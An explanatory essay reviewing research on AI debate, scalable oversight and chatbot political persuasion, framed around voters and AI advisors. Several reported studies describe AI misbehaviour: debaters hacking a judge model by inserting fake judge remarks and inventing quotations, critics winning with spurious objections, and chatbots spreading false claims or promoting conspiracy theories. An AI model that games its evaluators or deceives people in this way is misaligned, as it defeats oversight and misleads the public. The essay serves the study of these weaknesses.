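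A campaign could do something similar with an economic report. Suppose the report concludes that the housing plan pushed up rents, based on 300 estimates that each look reasonable. The voter's advisor might have good reason to think the conclusion is wrong but be unable to say which estimates are off. Barnes and Christiano note a related difficulty for honest experts, who are often justified in being 90% confident of something they could not prove to a layperson step by step in a reasonable time.

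They had more success against other dishonest tactics. One was paltering, which is misleading people with true claims. Their rules originally made the honest debater pick one claim to attack, which didn't help when all the claims were true, so they let her dispute whether the claims supported the answer. Another tactic was to say something ambiguous and decide later what it had meant. They proposed countering this by saving a copy of an AI debater when it makes a statement. The opponent can question the copy later, and because the copy has no record of the rest of the debate, it cannot choose whichever meaning has become convenient. A voter's advisor can also dispute what the rent figure implies, but it cannot make the campaign's chatbot submit to cross-examination.

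### Making the other side find the mistake

Later work tried to remove the need for an all-powerful honest debater. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates that the honest side can win with a manageable amount of computing, even if its opponent uses vastly more. But the debaters have to write out a complete argument that a human could check. For a change to a computer program, they would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that such an argument can be far too long to produce even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

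Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to the idea of narrowing a dispute down, but change who has to find the flaw. The debate has four steps:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, states how probable each smaller claim is.
3. Alice picks one of Bob's probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
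4. The two repeat the process on that smaller claim, until they reach something a person can judge.

Alice now has to find an error in Bob's probabilities, instead of Bob having to find the error in her argument, and if neither can find a flaw, Bob wins. In the RSA example, Bob could give each of the two dishonest claims a probability of 50%. The claims cannot both be true, so Alice's conclusion fails unless she can show in which direction one of the estimates is wrong. She can't do this because she doesn't know where the factors are either.

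Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using about as much computation as the prover. An honest prover can also win, but only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its smaller claims do not greatly change the conclusion. Suppose an argument has 100 independent steps, all of which must be true. If each step is 99.9% likely, the whole argument is about 90% likely. If each is 99% likely, the whole argument is only about 37% likely. A dishonest debater could therefore defeat a correct argument by lowering each estimate by less than one percentage point. Barnes and Christiano had the same difficulty with honest arguments about physics, where the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single step.

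The first version of the proof contained an error in the definition of stability. Three of the co-authors found and fixed it, and a July 2026 revision contains the corrected theorem. The theorem still assumes that the problem can be broken down into parts that people can judge, and that the prover can find at least one stable way of breaking it down. If every breakdown is unstable, the procedure rejects the argument even if it is right.

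That caution suits a developer deciding whether to reward an AI system's answer. It is less useful to a voter, because the voter still has to vote and would hear the same doubts about a false claim as about a true claim that rests on a delicate argument. The proof also constructs Bob's strategy by repeatedly playing Alice against herself. A developer who trains both systems can do this, but a voter's advisor would not normally have a copy of the campaign's chatbot.

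### When the judge makes regular mistakes

People still decide the small points at the end of these debates, so the kind of mistakes they make matters. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes systematic human error as a weak point of debate.

The prime-number example shows why predictable errors are worse than random ones. If a judge errs at random on one number in 100, Alice's false count of 26 would succeed in about one debate in 100. Another judge might be right about every number except 91, which this judge believes is prime. If Alice knows this, she can place her extra prime at 91 and win every time. An honest count of 25 would lose, because Bob could lead the judge to 91 and accuse Alice of missing a prime. Both judges are right 99% of the time, but when a debate narrows to a single point, a debater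 may be able to choose the point on which the judge is wrong. Winning this way is called judge hacking.

People have many such weak spots. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda lists prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. A campaign that holds data on a voter may know roughly which ones apply to her.

Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata show theoretically that judges' systematic errors could allow dishonest debaters to win, and argue that diverse juries might reduce the danger (summarised in Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*). If three judges each misjudge whether one number is prime, and the number is different for each judge, at least two of them will always be right and a majority vote will never fail. But if all three believe that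 91 is prime, adding more judges with the same belief doesn't help.

Carro and colleagues ran initial tests of juries, using debates about little-known developments in science and technology. Among human jurors, a confidence-weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. When the jurors were copies of a single AI model and most started with the same false belief, majority voting preserved the error, and larger panels did not help. The debaters argued for assigned statements and did not search for claims that a jury would misjudge, so the results don't show how well juries would do against an opponent that does. A voter reading messages on her phone also usually judges them alone.

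### When biased informants reveal the truth

Economists studied a similar problem decades before AI debate. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when a decision-maker can learn the truth from people who each want to influence the decision. They assumed that the information is verifiable, so an informant can mislead by omitting facts but not by inventing them.

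A single informant may be enough for the truth to come out if the listener is sufficiently sceptical and knowledgeable. Suppose a councillor running for mayor could publish her attendance record but does not. A sceptical voter will assume that the record is bad, so councillors with excellent records publish them. Those with fairly good records then have to publish too, or voters will assume that theirs are among the worst. In the end, only councillors with the worst records don't publish. This works only if the voter knows that attendance records exist and what the candidate wants her to believe. In the example of the rents, a voter who never thinks of the neighbouring cities doesn't notice that their figures are missing.

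Competition between informants can make up for what the listener doesn't know, provided their interests are sufficiently opposed. As the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica put it, someone must want the truth known, whatever it is. The housing plan's sponsor wants voters to see the comparison with other cities if the plan slowed the rise in rents, and the other candidate wants them to see it if the plan made rents rise faster. Either way, the voter gets the figures without having to know to ask for them. Where interests are less opposed, Milgrom and Roberts find that competition is generally not enough by itself and the listener has to be sceptical as well. Their result supports the idea that opposed parties bring out evidence, but it doesn't cover outright lies, because their model assumes that informants don't tell them.

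Even opponents sometimes prefer to withhold information. Aköz and Samsonov (2025) model informed parties who can bargain over what the listener gets to learn. Two candidates who have both taken money from the same property developer, for example, have good reason not to raise the subject. Adding informants can also leave the listener knowing less. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that when disclosing evidence is costly, each informant may disclose less because others are disclosing more.

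### Which of these conditions does an election campaign meet?

A race between two candidates largely meets the condition of opposed interests. One candidate's loss is the other's gain, so each usually wants people to know facts that would damage the other. The main exceptions are facts that embarrass both. The incentive is weaker in a race with several candidates, because a candidate who exposes a rival may mostly help a third.

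Campaigns only partly meet the condition that claims be provable. Voters can check past rents, council votes and public spending against records, but they can't check a candidate's motives or how an untried plan would affect rents, and campaigns are often about these things.

The condition that the listener be sceptical or informed is harder to meet, especially when campaigns tailor their messages. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) models campaigners who use personal data to decide what to tell each voter. Voters can benefit from this, depending partly on how much the campaigners compete and whether voters are wary of the data collection. But private messages weaken the competition that Milgrom and Roberts rely on, because a rival who never sees a message cannot supply what it leaves out. An advisor that reads the voter's messages could restore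 some of that competition.

A political campaign has almost none of the rules that put a liar at a disadvantage in a debate. Nobody requires the two sides to be equally strong, to commit to a claim, or to narrow a disagreement to a single point. If a chatbot's rent comparison is shown to be wrong, it can change the subject to crime, and the voter may still like its candidate. Her AI advisor can trace the original claim to its source and show her what it finds, but it cannot force the chatbot to answer or make it lose the argument.

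## Does the advantage hold for other tasks, judges and training methods?

In Khan and colleagues' experiments, the judges could not read the story and had no prior opinion about it, and nobody had trained the debaters to win. Later researchers changed the task, the judges, the debaters' training and their style of argument. Most of their results are relevant only to the first premise, because they show whether debate helps a judge. A few also provide evidence about the second premise by showing what happens as debaters become more skilled.

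### When the judge can see the evidence

Voters can often look up the same statistics as a campaign but may not know what the figures mean. A debater cannot help these voters just by quoting a hidden text.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tested debates between stronger models, judged by weaker ones, on questions in mathematics, programming and logic. Debate's lead over consultancy was smaller here than on the hidden stories. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, judges who read a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered without one. They could do worse if they were much weaker than the debaters or the same model as them, so debate may work best when the gap in ability is moderate. But the experiments produced some evidence that judges became more accurate as the AI systems became more capable.

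The results may be weak because developers train models to answer questions, which gives them little practice at judging debates. In a small study posted on a forum, *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*, researchers therefore trained the judges on 500 finished debates and their correct answers. GPT-4o debated exam-style questions on subjects such as chemistry, law and history. On 1,000 new questions, the trained GPT-3.5 judge was right 73.2% of the time, compared with 69.2% for a copy trained on the same questions without debates. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 79.3% and 73.0%. A GPT-3.5 judge with no special training never did better when shown debates than the copy trained without them.

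The trained GPT-3.5 judge was also more accurate when the debaters had higher Elo ratings, as the second premise predicts. But one reader suggested that unfamiliarity alone could have lowered its accuracy on weaker models' debates, because it had been trained on GPT-4o's. Letting GPT-4o choose among four drafts did not significantly raise its rating, although Khan and colleagues had used this method to make debaters more persuasive.

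### A critic that is free to agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), no model has to defend a wrong answer. A strong model, the proposer, solves a problem as well as it can. The same model, acting as a critic, then decides whether it agrees with the solution and explains why. A weaker model reads the problem, the solution and the exchange, and judges whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends its own solution and there is no critic.

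The researchers tested three pairs of models on 976 programming problems and two pairs on 120 logic puzzles. Their measure, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything. Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points over consultancy for three of the five pairs and made no difference for the other two. The judges that benefited mostly got better at catching errors, approving 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the incorrect solutions while rejecting about as many correct ones as before.

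In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. Neither was true of the other two pairs. In a sample of correct verdicts from one of the judges in those two pairs, the judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, depending on the format, but in only 16% to 31% with one. In the remaining cases with a critic, it tended to summarise what the critic had written. With only five pairs, the researchers treat these conditions as a hypothesis, and they could not fully separate them from the models' general ability.

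Rebuttals made almost no difference. In the pairs that benefited, the judge gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether it saw the whole debate or only the critic's first statement. If people respond the same way, a voter's advisor could post one good correction and not reply further.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added mathematics problems and reported plain accuracy. Debate was significantly more accurate than consultancy in five of eight combinations of task and models, by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points. For one pair of models on mathematics, debate clearly beat consultancy, but the judge scored just as well when it saw only the solution, with no defence or criticism, so debate had only avoided the harm done by a one-sided defence.

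Elasky and colleagues also suspect that judges often copied the critic, despite instructions to check both sides. In one pair, the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it classified correctly, was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop probably occurred because the critic made its mistakes on harder questions.

Copying a more capable critic works well as long as the critic is honest. The researchers did not ask anyone to mislead the judge, and one reader of the post objected that the procedure was a "scaffolded grader" (an aid for marking answers) rather than adversarial debate. The results suggest that a capable, honest advisor could help a citizen notice errors, but they do not show whether it could defeat a persuader committed to a false claim. The researchers also did not vary the debaters' skill while keeping the judge the same, so these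 experiments do not test the second premise.

### Judges who already hold beliefs

Voters usually have some opinion before they hear an argument. Carro and colleagues therefore asked people what they believed about a subject before showing them anything. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten developments in science and technology, including supersonic passenger aircraft. American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for these aircraft, but someone who thinks they never existed is likely to accept the false claim that the policy dealt only with exploratory research.

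About half the participants began with the correct general belief about their topic and half with the false one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the two statements, in three turns of at most 100 words. They had no source text that the judge lacked, but they knew far more about these topics than the participants, who were not experts.

The study collected 507 human decisions across five conditions. People who read a debate about the statement they were judging became more accurate, going from 41.3% correct before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). Questioning a single expert instead did not significantly change people's accuracy (51.3% before, 48.8% after), but it did make them more confident.

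The 16-point rise overstates the advantage of debate, because the debate group happened to start ten percentage points below the consultancy group and so had more room to improve. The debate group finished nine points ahead, but its final accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and well below the 88% that people reached in Khan and colleagues' debates.

Confident participants were right more often. Carro and colleagues combined the debate group with participants who later discussed the debate with others. Immediately after the debate, 61.3% of this combined group were correct, compared with 74.0% of those who were at least 75% confident. Another group read a debate about one statement and then judged a different statement on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance, so it is unclear whether what people learn from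 one debate carries over to related questions.

The confidence-weighted vote described earlier was the most accurate method. In groups that read the debate and then discussed it, discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after.

Debate helped AI judges less. The researchers first tested them without a starting belief. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which just missed statistical significance. Three other commercial models showed no significant change. A small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The larger models probably knew most of the facts already, and the small ones may have weighed the arguments poorly.

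The researchers also instructed judge models to adopt a true or a false belief about the topic. With Claude Sonnet 4, debate pushed both groups further toward the belief they were given. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% among judges with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% among those with the false one. Debate helped Gemini 2.5 Pro judges with the false belief, raising their accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%. These judges may have been following instructions more than holding beliefs, so the results are a poor guide to how a partisan voter would respond.

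The human results are more relevant to citizens, and they support the first premise for people who start out mistaken about a fact. The debaters were the same model throughout, so the study provides no evidence about the second premise. The researchers also wrote the true and false statements themselves, and no experts checked them.

### Training debaters to win

Training can teach a model new arguments, whereas choosing among its drafts can only select arguments it would already sometimes write. A campaign with enough data on voters' reactions could train its chatbot to persuade.

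*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) kept the task of debating hidden stories and trained a model by having it debate itself. Each debater had to defend the wrong answer half the time. This training made the judge more accurate, which supports the second premise in much the same setting that Khan and colleagues used.

Google DeepMind researchers changed the task as well. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model plays both Alice, who solves competition-style mathematics problems, and Bob, who criticises her solutions. A weaker model votes eight times on whether each of Alice's final answers is correct, and the two players split the reward in proportion to the votes. If six votes favour Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

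They first trained Alice without Bob. The judge approved more and more of her solutions while fewer of them were correct. Alice had learned to insert fake remarks from the judge or from Bob. By 30% of the way through training, she did so in about 90% of her solutions. This judge hacking by a lone speaker resembles the fall in accuracy that Khan and colleagues saw when their consultants became more persuasive.

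With Bob present, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy did not collapse. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when she trained alone. Training her directly on the right answers produced 77.3%, so debate closed a little under half of the gap between training alone and training on the answers. The gain is small, but avoiding the collapse makes debate more useful, because a developer who has no answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked.

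The good result depended on limiting Bob's critiques to between 50 and 150 words. In preliminary trials without a limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long answers. The researchers think that, without such restrictions, judge hacking is "probably the default result" of training with debate. But the limit also keeps Bob from fully explaining some real errors, which take more than 150 words to explain.

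Instructions to be honest had little effect. In some runs, the researchers told Bob to confirm correct solutions and to criticise only errors that mattered. He learned to find fault anyway, because he got a higher reward whenever the judge rejected Alice's answer. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob even invented quotations from Alice's solution and easily swayed the judge. Giving Alice a chance to reply undid part of the damage.

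The researchers also told Alice to give wrong answers. With training, she learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems correctly, both with and without Bob, apparently because that was the easier way to win. This suggests that truth can have an advantage when a speaker is free to choose what to argue for, but a campaign's chatbot usually doesn't have that freedom.

Bob learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well when the researchers trained him separately using the answer key. But he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the right verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for Bob to learn from, or too hard to change. An AI advisor could likewise identify a false claim and still struggle to persuade the voter.

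Wells and colleagues trained debaters on mathematics at about the same time, but the results were less encouraging. According to the summary in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge became easier to exploit. The problems were also easier, and the model could already solve most of them when training began. A developer who wants only the solutions may be able to tolerate such a critic. But a citizen is in the judge's position, and a persuader could act as the critic, for instance by attacking an accurate report on rents with serious-sounding but empty objections.

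In both experiments the solver and the critic improved together, so it is hard to tell what a more persuasive critic contributes. A third group, Arcadia Alignment, varied the two separately, without any training. Its researchers generated 50 solutions to each of 28 questions in programming, formal mathematics and visual logic, and 50 critiques of each solution. They could then calculate what would happen if the solver submitted the most convincing of several solutions, or the critic used the most damaging of several critiques.

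When only the solver could choose and there was no critic, the judge approved more of the programming solutions, but fewer of them were correct. Adding an ordinary critic corrected this. On the three tasks tested, the accuracy came from having a critic at all. Making the critic more persuasive, by letting it choose the most damaging of ten critiques, made no measurable difference on any of them. The researchers caution that their method could have missed small benefits and that the questions may have been too easy to reveal them.

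### When style sways the verdict

Khan and colleagues' debaters won partly by finding real evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) studied a kind of persuasiveness unrelated to evidence.

In one experiment, 369 judges each read one debate about a detective story that they had not read. One side accused the real culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers of the original story had thought guilty. Both sides had to keep to the facts of the story. In most of the debates, one side also argued in a style meant to exploit a common bias, such as the tendency to trust long or technical-sounding arguments. That side was sometimes right and sometimes wrong about the culprit.

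Manipulative style moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This is half the difference between a side's chance of winning when it used a manipulative style and its chance when its opponent did, which was about 17 points. The four styles studied had estimated effects of 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself because fewer people had seen each one.

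The experiment probably overstates the power of ordinary rhetoric. Liu and colleagues first screened the debates with six AI judges, and kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one judge towards the manipulative side and none away from it. The opponent's speeches also stayed the same in every version, so the opponent could not point out the manipulation.

A voter's advisor could point out the manipulation, and some evidence suggests this would help. Only about three in ten people correctly identified the manipulative side, but they chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. However, the researchers asked people which side was manipulative after the verdict, so some may just have found fault with the side they had already rejected.

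The order of speaking seemed to matter too. People chose the real culprit 63% of the time when the side arguing for that answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The order was fixed within each story and there were only four stories, so part of this gap may reflect differences between the stories.

Together, the two figures imply that people were right only about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. Like Khan and colleagues' judges, they had less information than the two opposed debaters. But a detective story is designed to support more than one explanation, and a single quotation seldom settles who did it. People whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others who gave explanations. Many political disputes also support more than one explanation. Accurate statistics on rents, for example, may fit several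 accounts of why rents rose.

### Does the advantage grow with skill?

These studies support the first premise under certain conditions. Debate tends to help when the debaters know something the judge doesn't, or are better at recognising errors, and when the judge can use what they say. It helps less when the evidence can be interpreted in conflicting ways.

There is less evidence for the second premise. Training debaters on hidden stories made the judge more accurate, and the forum study found higher accuracy with higher-rated debaters. Where the judge could see the whole problem, stronger critics had no measurable effect in one experiment and learned to exploit the judge in another. In Google DeepMind's experiment, the judge stayed about as reliable as the debaters improved, which is a success for a training method but not an increase in reliability. The manipulative styles made a speaker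 more persuasive whichever side it was on. Greater skill therefore seems to favour the truth when it consists of finding and presenting evidence that the judge can check. Better AI would automatically protect citizens better only if this is the kind of skill that improves.

| What changed | Who judged | Effect on accuracy | Does it bear on growth with skill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden text (*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*) | Weaker models | No consistent gain over answering alone | Some evidence of growth |
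| No hidden text, judges trained on debates (*GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*) | Two weaker models | Up 4 and 6 points | Yes: higher with higher-rated debaters, but the cause is disputed |
| Critic free to agree (Elasky and colleagues) | Weaker models | Up 2.5 to 10.9 points over consultancy in five of eight combinations; no significant change in three | No |
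| Judges with prior beliefs (Carro and colleagues) | People | 41.3% to 57.6% with debate; 51.3% to 48.8% with one expert; 45.8% to 65.3% with weighted voting | No |
| AI judges in the same debates (Carro and colleagues) | Eight models | Mixed, from a 6-point gain to a 25-point loss when given no starting belief | No |
| Debaters trained on hidden stories (*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*) | A model | Judge's accuracy rose | Yes: supports growth |
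| Solver and critic trained together, with word limits (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*) | A weaker model | Solver peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% without a critic | Yes: judge's reliability held steady but did not rise |
| Solver and critic trained together (Wells and colleagues) | A weaker model | Solutions improved, but the judge became easier to exploit | Yes: counts against growth |
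| Critic added, then made more persuasive (Arcadia Alignment) | Weaker models | Adding a critic generally made the chosen solutions more accurate | Yes: no measurable benefit from a more persuasive critic |
| Manipulative style (Liu and colleagues) | 369 people | Verdicts moved 8.6 points towards the side using it, right or wrong | In part: persuasiveness from style did not depend on being right |

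## Does truth still have an advantage when a single AI does the talking?

A voter chatting with a campaign's chatbot is in the position of a judge in a consultancy, because nobody else is there to answer it. In Khan and colleagues' consultancies, unlike in their debates, the model judge became less accurate as the speaker became more persuasive. The voter may be worse off than that judge. The researchers had the consultant argue for the correct answer half the time, and the judge's only task was to find that answer. A campaign picks its side for its own reasons, and the voter may be giving its messages only part of her attention.

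Far more people have taken part in studies of conversations with a single AI than have judged AI debates. Most of these studies measure how far the AI moves people's opinions, and some also check whether its claims are accurate. Neither measurement is enough to show that truth has an advantage, because that requires the same AI to argue for the correct side in some conversations and the incorrect side in others.

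### What makes a lone AI persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy position on a 100-point scale, talked with a model instructed to persuade them to support it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid in full, but they stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes.

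A conversation shifted people's views 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues then examined why some models were more persuasive than others. Training a model with ten times the computing power added about 1.6 points. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than one point, despite widespread worry about personally tailored messages. How developers trained a model after its initial training could matter more than either. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers believed to be about the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

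One of the methods they tested closely resembles what Khan and colleagues did with their debaters. At each turn, a model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a second model, trained on more than 56,000 earlier conversations, chose the one it predicted would change the person's mind the most. In the debate experiments, choosing among drafts had made the judge more accurate. Here, with no opponent, it made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive, and the share of their claims that were accurate fell by 2.2 percentage points. The debate result concerns the accuracy of the judge's verdict, while this one concerns the accuracy of the speaker's claims, but both fit the idea that selecting for persuasion is safer when an opponent can respond.

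The researchers also compared eight sets of instructions. Telling the model to present facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Telling it to appeal to people's moral values, or to draw out their views before arguing, worked less well than the simple instruction to persuade.

To see why facts worked, the researchers counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the experimental conditions, and for 75% among models that had been through a commercial developer's own training. People apparently respond to evidence, or at least to what looks like evidence. Khan and colleagues' better debaters also won partly by supplying more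 evidence, but their judges saw marks showing which quotations were genuine, while participants in the British experiments had no such marks.

### More facts, but less accurate ones

Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% of them accurate. On a sample of messages, its ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). Changes that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the figure fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

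Although a smaller percentage of claims were accurate, people heard more accurate claims as well as more inaccurate ones. When instructed to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Someone talking to it therefore heard roughly 15 accurate claims and 10 inaccurate ones, compared with at most about 8 accurate and 2 inaccurate under other instructions.

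The researchers also picked out the conversations that combined the most persuasive features. These moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. These conversations contained 22 claims each, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with between five and six claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in the average conversation. A defensive advisor reading along would have to find six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

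The evidence suggests that the models did not persuade people by lying. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. Across the experimental conditions, the number of false claims did not predict persuasiveness once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, said, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." Rand's explanation for the false claims is that a chatbot pressed for more and more facts eventually runs out of good ones.

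This is mildly encouraging for an honest advisor. If a false claim persuades no better than a true one, sticking to the truth makes the advisor neither more nor less persuasive in any single exchange. But an honest advisor may have fewer claims to use. There may be only five or six reliable statistics on how the housing plan affected rents, whereas a chatbot that invents figures can always produce another. A further result suggests that accuracy need not reduce persuasiveness. When the researchers trained open-source models to imitate earlier conversations that had been highly persuasive, the models' claims became about five points more accurate and no less persuasive.

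In the British experiments, the researchers could measure how accurate the speaker was, but not whether the listener ended up closer to a correct answer. A larger sample would not solve this problem, because the participants were rating policies, and most policies are not simply true or false. A model could argue for a bad policy using only accurate claims, or for a good one using invented figures.

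### Conversations about candidates

*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes how Hause Lin and colleagues tested the same kind of conversation during elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. People talked with a chatbot that supported one of the leading candidates. Two months before the 2024 American election, a chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in the two previous presidential elections. A chatbot for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

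Facts mattered here too, and the chatbots became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using any. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release on the study, adds that the chatbots were instructed to be respectful and fact-based. Most of their claims were accurate, but in all three countries, chatbots supporting candidates on the right made more inaccurate claims than those supporting candidates on the left. The researchers checked the claims with an AI fact-checker that they had compared with professional human fact-checkers, and politically balanced groups of ordinary people confirmed the difference.

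The American figures don't clearly show a truth advantage. The chatbot with the less accurate claims also changed fewer minds, but that may be because Harris voters held their views more firmly than Trump voters did, and fact-checking can't establish which candidate was the correct answer. The accuracy gap is more useful as a warning about advisors. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, in a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, attribute it to imbalances in the models' knowledge. An advisor built on the same model could have the same imbalances, so it might reliably correct one party's errors and repeat the other's. It would then fail Tarsney's test of political neutrality for defensive systems, even if its developers had no political aim.

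The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and a real campaign might be less open about it. The psychologist Jacob Teeny gave Science News the example of a chatbot that, when asked about dinner, mentions that the dish is a candidate's favourite. An advisor that looked only for political arguments would find none to rebut in that reply.

### Arguing both ways about conspiracy theories

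Conspiracy theories are better suited to testing for a truth advantage, because most of the well-known ones are false. In an early experiment, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo talk with 2,190 people about a conspiracy theory that each of them believed. The conversations reduced belief by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. According to Waldron, later work found that such conversations also reduced belief when people thought they were talking to a human expert, which suggests that the arguments mattered more than the authority of AI. But because the AI argued only for the truth, these experiments cannot show whether it would have been just as effective arguing for the conspiracy theories.

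In 2026, researchers reported four experiments in which an AI argued for or against conspiracy theories, with 3,996 Americans taking part. Each participant described a theory they were unsure about, commonly one about the assassination of John F. Kennedy, the moon landing or the attacks of 11 September 2001. Participants then rated how likely the theory was to be true, from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only those whose rating fell between 25 and 75. A random half talked with an AI that argued for the theory, and the rest talked with one that argued against it. Participants sent four or five messages on average.

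| Participants | AI system | What its instructions allowed | Change in average belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,092 | GPT-4o, retrained so that it rarely refused requests | Inventing evidence | Up 13.6 points or down 12.1 |
| 814 | Standard GPT-4o | Inventing evidence | Similar in both directions |
| 818 | Standard GPT-4o | Accurate and truthful arguments only | Up about 5 points or down about 11 |
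| 1,272 | Four newer models | Inventing evidence | Differed sharply between models |

In the first experiment, the AI raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against one. The difference in size between the two effects was not statistically significant. The result was much the same with standard GPT-4o, so OpenAI's ordinary safeguards did not stop the model from promoting conspiracy theories on request. The single AI was about equally persuasive on both sides, unlike Khan and colleagues' debaters, who were more persuasive when they argued for the correct side.

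People did not sense that anything was wrong, either. Those who had talked with the AI that promoted a theory rated it as more informative and collaborative than the other participants rated the AI that argued against one. They also reported greater trust in AI afterwards. A citizen who judges an AI by how helpful it seems may therefore prefer one that misleads her.

The choice of participants probably affected these results. People who are unsure about a subject often know little that would help them catch a false claim. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that truth had no advantage when a lone AI advisor discussed reasoning questions participants were unsure of. It did have an advantage on the first questions participants discussed, which they had answered confidently. A voter with firm and accurate knowledge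 of the city's housing market may therefore be harder to mislead than the conspiracy experiments suggest, but a campaign would most like to reach unsure voters.

Two features of the design make the comparison less exact. The researchers had no group that skipped the persuasive conversation, so they could not measure whether people's ratings would have drifted without one. And because participants chose their own theories, arguing against the theory was not always the same as arguing for the truth. Some chose the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which remains in dispute.

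### Correcting the false claims afterwards

The researchers did not want to leave people with false beliefs, so they corrected everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory. Participants read an on-screen notice that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and had to confirm that they understood. Then they talked with a fresh copy of GPT-4o told to identify and rebut each false claim. Afterwards, they typically believed the theory less than they had before the experiment.

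This is the closest any of these experiments came to testing a defensive advisor, and the outcome was good. A second, corrective conversation undid the effect of the misleading one, at least when it followed immediately, and even produced some net movement towards the truth.

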